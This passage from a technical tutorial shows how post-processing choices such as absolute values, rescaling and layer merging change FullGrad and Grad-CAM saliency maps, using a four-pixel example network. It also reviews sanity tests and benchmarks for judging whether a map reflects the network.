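The result depends on whether absolute values are taken before or after resizing. Taking them before gives (1, 1.75, 3.25, 4), which rises steadily from left to right. Taking them after gives (1, 0.25, 2.75, 4), where pixel 2 is the darkest only because the interpolated values pass through zero near it.

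### How FullGrad arrives at pixel 1

Applying FullGrad's absolute values, rescaling and enlargement to the terms in the completeness table gives these maps:

| Map after post-processing | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Bias of $a$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Bias of $b$ | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Bias of $c$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bias of $d$ | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
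| Sum | 3 | 1.75 | 0.69 | 1.56 |

Applying the operations one at a time shows which of them moves the brightest spot:

| Version of the sum | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed, with enlarged maps divided by 2 | 4 | −5.125 | −0.375 | 4.5 |
| Signed, without the division | 5 | −4.25 | 0.25 | 5 |
| Absolute values, not rescaled | 17 | 7.75 | 4.25 | 13 |
| Absolute values, rescaled | 3 | 1.75 | 0.69 | 1.56 |

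The version in the top row adds up to 3, the class score, and pixel 4 is brightest. Leaving out the division counts layer 2 twice, so pixels 1 and 4 tie. Taking absolute values then puts pixel 1 ahead, because its input term of 9 and layer-1 bias term of −6 add up to 3 with their signs but 15 without them. Pixel 4's terms, 8 and −4, add up to 4 with their signs and 12 without them.

Rescaling doesn't change the top-ranked pixel, but it moves pixel 2 from third place to second. Before rescaling, the map for $d$ peaks at 1 and the input map peaks at 9, but afterwards they count equally. Channel $c$ vanishes because its map is constant, even though it contributes 2 of the 3 points in the score and its activations make up the whole positive part of the calculation.

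Channel $c$ disappears only in programs that set constant maps to zero, such as AiTLAS, an open-source toolbox for satellite images. The tests in *From Formulas to Protocols* (2026), a study of segmentation metrics, leave constant maps unchanged. With constant maps unchanged, $c$ adds 1 to every pixel, and FullGrad gives (4, 2.75, 1.69, 2.56). The ranking stays the same, but the darkest pixel rises from 23% to 42% of the brightest pixel's value. Rescaling the finished map would remove this difference.

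Srinivas and Fleuret mention that a user can omit the multiplication by the input. The input map then starts from the gradient (3, 3, 1, 2), and the FullGrad map becomes (3, 2.75, 0.58, 1.17). Pixel 2 is now almost as bright as pixel 1, because its gradient is no longer multiplied by its value of 0.

Enlarging the map for $d$ also misplaces some of the saliency. Cell 1 depends only on pixels 1 and 2, but pixel 3 receives 0.25 from it. Within the cell, pixel 1 gets more than pixel 2, even though pixel 2 is what makes $d$ active. A reviewer of the FullGrad paper raised the related concern that adding bias-gradients position by position across layers, instead of tracing each unit's full receptive field, could make the explanation less precise at the input (published reviews, NeurIPS 2019).

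### Adding one map per layer

Taking one map from each layer gives a very different result from FullGrad. The absolute layer-1 totals are (3, 6, 1, 4), and rescaling turns them into (0.4, 1, 0, 0.6). The absolute layer-2 totals are (1, 4), which become (0, 1) after rescaling and (0, 0.25, 0.75, 1) after resizing. Adding the two final layer maps gives (0.4, 1.25, 0.75, 1.6).

Pixel 2 is brightest in the layer-1 map, but layer 2 gives pixel 4 a lead of 0.75, which reverses the order. Pixel 1, the brightest in the FullGrad map, is now the darkest. After a final rescaling, a threshold of 0.5 would keep only pixel 1 from the FullGrad map and only pixels 2 and 4 from this one. *From Formulas to Protocols* gives another example of rescaling interacting with a threshold, in which predictions with the right shape but low confidence ranked last before min-max rescaling and first after it.

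The Grad-CAM code in AiTLAS, which is based on pytorch-grad-cam, averages the layers when a user selects more than one. The pytorch-grad-cam page recommends this for users who are unsure which layer to choose. For the small network, the steps are:

| Step | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, after ReLU and rescaling | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 2, after ReLU, rescaling and resizing | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
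| Average | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 1 |
| Average, rescaled again | 0.14 | 0 | 0.29 | 1 |

Pixel 3 ends up twice as bright as pixel 1, although Grad-CAM at layer 1 gives −2 to pixel 3 and 2.5 to pixel 1 before the ReLU. The ReLU sets the −2 to zero before the layers are combined, so this negative evidence can't offset the brightness that pixel 3 receives from its neighbour through cell 2.

### Comparing the maps with changed pixels

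In a network this small, we can easily change one pixel at a time and recalculate the score. A value of 2 is a natural replacement because both layer-1 filters are inactive there. Zero, or black, is a common choice in practice.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation at layer 1 | 3 | −6 | −1 | 4 |
| Drop in the score when the pixel becomes 2 | 2 | −4 | −1 | 5 |
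| Drop in the score when the pixel becomes 0 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 9 |

Changing pixel 4 has the largest effect with either replacement. This counts against the two maps that are brightest elsewhere, FullGrad at pixel 1 and the absolute layer-1 totals at pixel 2. The order of the other pixels depends on the replacement, and pixel 2 can't have an effect in the last row because it is already black.

For a replacement value of 2, gradient × activation gets every sign right but overstates the effect of pixel 2 and understates that of pixel 4. As pixel 2 rises from 0 to 2, the activation of $b$ falls from 2 to 0. Halfway through, $d$ switches off in cell 1, and the gradient at $b$ changes from −3 to −1. The score therefore rises by 3 and then by 1, for a total of 4 instead of the predicted 6. As pixel 4 falls from 4 to 2, $d$ switches on in cell 2 halfway through, so the score falls by 2 and then by 3,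 for a total of 5. The absolute layer-1 map ranks pixel 2 above pixel 4 because the gradient holds only until one of these units switches.

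## Testing the merged map

A merged map can fit an object neatly and still have little to do with the class score. Four tests catch most such cases: computing the map for a second class, replacing the network's weights with random ones, removing pixels from the image, and repeating the first three with different post-processing. Saving the signed map along with the finished picture helps, because some failures show up in only one of them.

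### Explaining a second class

The test that takes the least compute needs one extra backward pass. Rebuffi and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet validation images, one from each class, and made two maps of each, for VGG-16's most and least likely classes. They computed the rank correlation between the two maps, which is 1 if the positions rank in the same order, −1 if the order is reversed and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. For one photograph, the most likely class was a Cardigan Welsh corgi and the least likely a black widow spider. The photograph contains no spider, so they expected the spider map to be uninformative and the correlation to be close to zero.

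Guided backpropagation clearly failed, with a correlation close to 1 at every layer. Grad-CAM and the plain sums of gradients and of gradient × activation had negative correlations. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the negative correlations to summing positive and negative contributions across channels. If a channel that responds to fur counts for "corgi" and against "spider", it adds to the corgi map and subtracts from the spider map. When many channels do this, the places that rank highest for one class rank lowest for the other.

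The four-pixel network and its second class, which has the opposite output weights, show how much the result depends on the treatment of signs.

| Treatment of the layer-1 map | First class | Second class | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 3, −6, −1, 4 | −3, 6, 1, −4 | −1 |
| ReLU after the sum | 3, 0, 0, 4 | 0, 6, 1, 0 | −0.89 |
| Absolute value after the sum | 3, 6, 1, 4 | 3, 6, 1, 4 | 1 |

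A correlation near 1 between the signed maps for two classes is a worrying result. Rebuffi and colleagues count values closer to zero as better, but a correlation of −1 is hardly a failure, since the signed map then depends completely on the class. However, taking absolute values in the next step would make those two maps identical.

If the maps all tend to highlight the centre of the picture, any two will look alike, which raises the correlation. The tester can measure this effect by also correlating maps from unrelated photographs. The test is more demanding if both classes are in the image, as in the restricted pointing game of Khakzar and colleagues, because the map then has to highlight a different object for each class.

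### The meta-saliency step

Rebuffi and colleagues also propose a way to make maps depend more on the class, which they call meta-saliency. Before making the map, the program takes one small training step on the image, as if the class under study were the correct label:

$$\theta' = \theta - 2\epsilon\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta, x).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\ell$ is the training loss for that class, and $\epsilon$ was 0.001 in their test. The program then computes the map as usual, but with weights $\theta'$. This takes one more forward and backward pass.

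The formula comes from replacing the loss with the loss after a training step, $\ell(\theta - \epsilon\nabla_\theta\ell,\, x)$. Its gradient contains second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. Rebuffi and colleagues approximate them by the difference between two ordinary gradients. With the right step size, two terms cancel, leaving only the ordinary gradient at $\theta'$.

Meta-saliency weakened the correlation between the maps for the most and least likely classes for nearly every method tested. With summed maps, the map for the least likely class had been nearly the reverse of the map for the most likely class, and it became closer to noise. That improves the score, but it doesn't show that the map for the correct class got better. The new map also describes a slightly different network from the one that made the prediction. Meta-saliency is therefore more useful for studying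 class sensitivity than for fixing a map that fails the test.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues introduced the next test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). The test usually randomises the network's weights one layer at a time, from the output down, and makes a new map after each step. A second version trains the network on shuffled labels. In both cases the resulting network doesn't make meaningful predictions, so a map that stays the same can't have been explaining the original network's predictions.

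Khakzar and colleagues ran the layer-by-layer version of the randomisation test on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images. Grad-CAM maps with absolute values hardly changed, and FullGrad's maps changed little. Grad-CAM++ became less sensitive to the weights in earlier layers. Guided backpropagation and two other methods that pass back only or mainly positive information also failed, but versions without that bias passed. Rebuffi and colleagues judged maps for three photographs by eye. The maps from gradient × activation and selective NormGrad looked random once the randomisation had gone past the fourth block.

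Taking absolute values can raise the similarity score even when every gradient has changed. In the four-pixel network, for example, the two classes have identical absolute maps.

The activations have a similar effect. Randomising from the top down changes the gradients that reach the layers below but leaves those layers' activations unchanged. Suppose a channel's activations follow an exponential distribution, with many small values and a few large ones, and its gradients are random numbers centred on zero. If new random gradients replace the old ones, the correlation between the old and new products is 0, but the correlation between their absolute values is about 0.47 because both contain the same activations.

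A 2023 paper by Binder and colleagues describes shortcomings of top-down randomisation. One reason for caution is that a map that uses the unchanged activations will keep some of its structure however well it reflects the gradients. It helps to compare the map with one made from the activations alone, summed over the same channels. If the tested map is no more similar to its original than the activations can account for, randomising the gradients has had its full effect.

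The similarity measure can also hide sign changes. Khakzar and colleagues compared the directions of edges in the maps. A common form of this comparison ignores which side of an edge is brighter, so it would treat a map and its negative as the same. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports the absolute value of the rank correlation, which has the same effect.

That paper also found a case in which the calculation changed much more than the map. It describes the backward pass as a set of random paths from the output to the input, then measures the distance between two networks' paths, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. The distance jumped as soon as the first layer was randomised and stayed near the level for a fully random network. Yet on ViT-B/16, an image transformer, one method's maps kept a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals after all the weights had been randomised.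 The map still fails the test in such a case, but the failure comes from reducing the calculation to one value per pixel.

Passing the test proves little by itself. A map of pure noise, drawn afresh each time, would pass easily.

### Removing the least salient pixels

A map that reflects the network should also predict how the output changes when the image changes. Srinivas and Fleuret tested this on VGG-16 by blacking out the most salient pixels first. Several methods did about as well as choosing pixels at random, because scattered black pixels disrupt the network wherever they are.

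Srinivas and Fleuret removed the least salient pixels first and measured the relative change in the output for the most confident class, as in their MNIST test. On the ImageNet validation set, with a VGG-16 that used batch normalisation, removing the pixels that FullGrad ranked lowest changed the output less than removing those ranked lowest by Grad-CAM, plain gradients, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients, or removing pixels at random.

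Srinivas and Fleuret say that removing the lowest-ranked pixels first only partly separates the effect of the black pixels from the effect of losing information. It also tests whether a map finds the unimportant regions. After the program removes the lower half of the ranking, the score does not depend on the order within the upper half.

As on MNIST, the test favors maps of absolute values, because removing evidence against the class also changes the output. Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge that their post-processing suits this test.

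A ReLU causes another problem because it can leave many pixels tied at zero. If 60% of a Grad-CAM map is exactly zero, the map doesn't determine which of those pixels to remove when a program removes the lowest 50%. One program may remove them row by row, which leaves a large black band and few new edges, while another may pick them at random, which scatters black dots over the background. The same map could get very different scores from the two programs, so a report of this test should state how the program breaks ties.

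### Removing pixels and retraining

Remove-and-retrain accounts for the damage from black pixels by training a new network on images whose most salient pixels have been blacked out. Because the new network has trained on images with black areas, a loss of accuracy should mean that useful information is gone. Srinivas and Fleuret ran this test on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with a nine-layer VGG network, and averaged three runs. FullGrad lowered accuracy more than Grad-CAM, plain gradients, integrated gradients and a squared version of SmoothGrad that had previously done well on this test.

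They advise caution because the new network may learn from parts of the image that the old one did not use, and because the positions of the missing pixels can help it identify the object. For example, if a map fits bottles so exactly that deleting its highest-scoring pixels leaves a bottle-shaped hole, the new network can learn to recognise the hole. Accuracy may then fall less than it would with a less precise map.

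The test therefore measures how much information about the label the map removes from a dataset, which is only indirectly related to how the original network used that information. It also requires a lot of computation, since comparing five methods at five levels of removal, with three runs each, takes 75 training runs.

Both of FullGrad's results are for the complete method, which takes absolute values, rescales each channel separately and merges all layers. They support that combination, but they can't show which part was responsible for the results.

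### Using another image's map as a control

The edges around removed pixels affect some maps more than others. A map from a deep layer removes large connected patches, while a gradient map removes thousands of scattered dots. The control that Grabska-Barwińska used, a map made for another photograph, corrects for this. She measures how much of the image signal is gone when the predicted class changes:

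$$e(x, s) = 1 - \frac{\lVert x_s \rVert}{\lVert x \rVert}.$$

Here $x$ is the image, $x_s$ is what remains after removal in the order given by map $s$, and the double bars mean the square root of the summed squares. The share of signal removed can differ from the share of pixels removed. For example, blacking out half of an evenly grey image removes 29% of the signal, because $1 - \sqrt{0.5} = 0.29$.

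With $\xi$ for the other photograph's map, the accuracy of a map is the difference

$$\delta e = e(x, s) - e(x, \xi).$$

Any advantage that comes from texture alone should appear in both terms and cancel.

Without the control, the two orders of removal gave conflicting results. Starting with the most salient pixels on VGG-16, she could remove only about 4% of the signal before the class changed, with every method, including FullGrad and plain gradients. Starting with the least salient pixels, she could remove 20% to 40%, depending on the method. After she subtracted the control, both orders ranked the methods similarly. For the average of all VGG-16 layers, the gap between the correct map and the control was 15 percentage points when she removed the least salient pixels first and 8 points when she removed the most salient first.

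The control maps also showed why merged maps do well on ordinary removal tests. When the maps came from the wrong photograph, she could still remove more of the image with merged maps than with single-layer maps, in either order. Adding coarse deep layers makes a map smoother, and removing parts of the image according to a smooth map disturbs the network less, even if the map marks the wrong places.

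On VGG-16, merging widened the gap to the control, so the maps became more accurate. On ResNet-50, averaging the top two layers let Grabska-Barwińska remove more pixels but didn't make the maps more accurate, so smoothing alone could explain that result. She counts a lower disturbance as an advantage in its own right, but it isn't evidence that a map highlights the right pixels.

She recommends comparing methods image by image, because the amount that can be removed depends heavily on the size of the object. She also recommends combining the two orders of removal where possible, which cancels some of the remaining effect of texture.

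Even a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network, would probably do better on this control with edges from the right photograph than with edges from another one. A good result is therefore much stronger evidence if the map has also passed the tests with a second class and random weights.

### Repeating the tests with different post-processing

The four-pixel network shows how the result of a removal test can reverse. Changing each pixel in turn to 2 produced score drops of 2, −4, −1 and 5, where negative drops are increases. The next table compares three versions of the same map with these drops and with their absolute values.

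| Map | Values | Correlation with the drop | Correlation with the size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 3, −6, −1, 4 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| ReLU after the sum | 3, 0, 0, 4 | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Absolute value after the sum | 3, 6, 1, 4 | −0.25 | 0.79 |

The signed map is best at predicting whether the score rises or falls and worst at predicting how much it changes, while the reverse is true of the absolute-value map. All three maps come from the same gradients and activations, so a ranking based on only one column depends on the post-processing as well as the method.

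Rescaling the finished map keeps the ranking of positions but changes scores that use the values themselves. For example, if a map has values of 8, 9, 10 and 9 and the object is at the third position, min-max rescaling raises the object's share of the total from 28% to 50%. The Gini coefficient, which measures how concentrated the values are, rises from 0.04 to 0.38.

Coarse maps and maps clipped at, for example, their 99th percentile have many pixels tied for the highest value, which can inflate a pointing game score. In *Playing the Network Backward*, KernelSHAP had the highest score, 96.1%. Its maps have one value per image patch, and a hit required only one pixel of the brightest patch to lie on the object. When the evaluators instead picked a single pixel from that patch at random, KernelSHAP lost its lead.

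A reasonable minimum is to repeat the tests with signed values, with a ReLU and with absolute values, and to rescale by channel in one run and by layer in another. The program has to compute the gradients only once for each image and class, so most of the extra computation is in the removal tests. If one method beats another under only one of these settings, the advantage is due to the setting.

### Post-processing inside benchmarks

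Benchmarks that compare many methods must choose in advance how to process the maps, and this choice can affect the ranking. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 methods on eight networks with 1,000 ImageNet images. Before scoring each map, they took its absolute value and min-max rescaled it so that differences in scale would not affect the results.

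The rule applies to every method but affects some more than others. Grad-CAM has no negative values to lose, while input × gradient and integrated gradients lose the distinction between evidence for and against the class. The table shows some results for ResNet-50. The pointing game used a box around the object, and the last column gives the share of the map's total inside the object's exact outline.

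| Method | Values before the rule | Pointing game | Share inside the outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute gradients | Non-negative | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Input × gradient | Signed | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| SmoothGrad | Signed | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| VarGrad (variance of gradients over noisy copies) | Non-negative | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| Grad-CAM | Non-negative | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| Random | – | 0.61 | 0.18 |

The two methods that scored best in the last column had no signs to discard. But absolute gradients did no better than input × gradient, so the rule is probably not the main reason for the gap. The pointing game with boxes also distinguishes poorly between methods. A random point hits the box 61% of the time, and eight of the eleven methods that work on ResNet-50 scored at least 0.92.

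Signs should matter more in the benchmark's faithfulness correlation. This test changes a random set of 224 pixels, 20 times per image, and compares the change in the output with the map's total over those pixels. With absolute values, a pixel that counts against the class has a positive value in the map even though removing it raises the score. However, the test could not separate any of the methods ($p = 0.57$). The correlations for single images had a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25, and correlations between 20 pairs of unrelated numbers would have one of about 0.23. With so much noise, the benchmark can't show whether keeping the signs would have helped.

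The example maps shown in a benchmark may be processed differently from the maps that are scored. Nishankar and colleagues scaled the values in their gallery of example maps by percentiles, so a map in the gallery differs from the version that received the score.

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) compared 17 methods on 20 measures in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* and found that the choice of measure can determine which method ranks best. On images, a method that covers parts of the picture with a moving patch ranked second by faithfulness correlation but sixteenth by a pixel-removal test, though both are supposed to measure faithfulness. For four of the methods, including input × gradient and Score-CAM, the measures agreed significantly better than random rankings in only about 27% of cases. Klein and colleagues therefore report the spread of a method's ranks along with the average.

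They also distrust complexity measures, which are meant to show how easy a map is to understand. These measures treat every pixel separately, so one connected patch from Grad-CAM can score as more complex than scattered dots. Nishankar and colleagues suspect the opposite bias, because a coarse map can score as concentrated just by having few cells. In both cases, the score depends partly on the size of the grid.

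*Playing the Network Backward* chooses each method's settings separately for each measure. It tried 2,021 configurations on 50 images, then chose one for locating objects and another for predicting the effect of removing pixels. These settings belong to the attribution methods, but they raise the same problem as the rules for absolute values. The next table gives results for the paper's own method on ViT-B/16, using 565 test images.

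| Configuration | Share inside the outline (higher is better) | Pixel removal, first 20% (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.509 | 6.97 |
| Chosen for locating objects | 0.711 | 7.48 |
| Chosen for pixel removal | – | 6.78 |

The configuration that located objects best did worse than the default at pixel removal, so the figures 0.711 and 6.78 describe two different maps. The paper avoids mixing configurations in its main table by reporting only one for each method. It also notes that agreement with an outline is not the same as faithfulness.

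Scoring every method under a common rule discards the signs that signed methods produce, while tuning each method freely favors those with many settings. The fairest comparison is to score each method twice, once in its published form and once under the common rule. A ranking that holds in both cases is much more convincing than either result alone.

### Failures and their visible signs

Many errors in building the merged map are visible in the map itself. The same visible sign can have several causes, so each row of the table includes a check to help identify the cause.

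| Visible sign | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Maps for "cat" and "dog" are bright on both animals | Absolute values before the channels or layers were added | Compare the signed maps for the two classes |
| Every edge in the photograph is bright, including the background | Early layers or activations dominate | Randomise the weights and see whether the edges stay |
| Fine detail on the wrong object | Too much weight on early layers | Look at the last layer's map alone |
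| One smooth blob, much the same for many photographs | Deep layers dominate, or the map follows the centre of the image | Use another image's map as a control |
| Bright spots in an empty part of the picture | Rescaling amplified weak channels | Add the channels without rescaling them |
| The whole background has a middle tone | Min-max rescaling moved zero | Divide by the largest absolute value instead |
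| The map is black except for a few pixels | A few extreme values set the scale | Clip at a percentile, for display only |
| A large area at full brightness with no peak | Clipping set in too low | Count the pixels that share the maximum |
| A regular checkerboard or ripples | Strided convolutions | Compare the spacing with the layer's grid |
| A dark rim or negative values around bright areas | Bicubic resizing | Switch to bilinear resizing |
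| Peaks near the border seem shifted | Different placement of the cell centres | Enlarge a map with one bright cell |
| A completely flat map | A gradient or bias map taken just before average pooling | Use gradient × activation at that layer |
| An almost empty map for one class | A ReLU removed mostly negative values | Print the signed minimum and maximum |
| The object is dark and its surroundings are bright | A reversed colour scale, or gradients of the loss instead of the class score | Check the sign on an image with one obvious object |
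| Nothing looks wrong, but the terms don't add up to the class score | Missing biases, or gradients from the wrong side of a ReLU | Add up all the terms before any post-processing |
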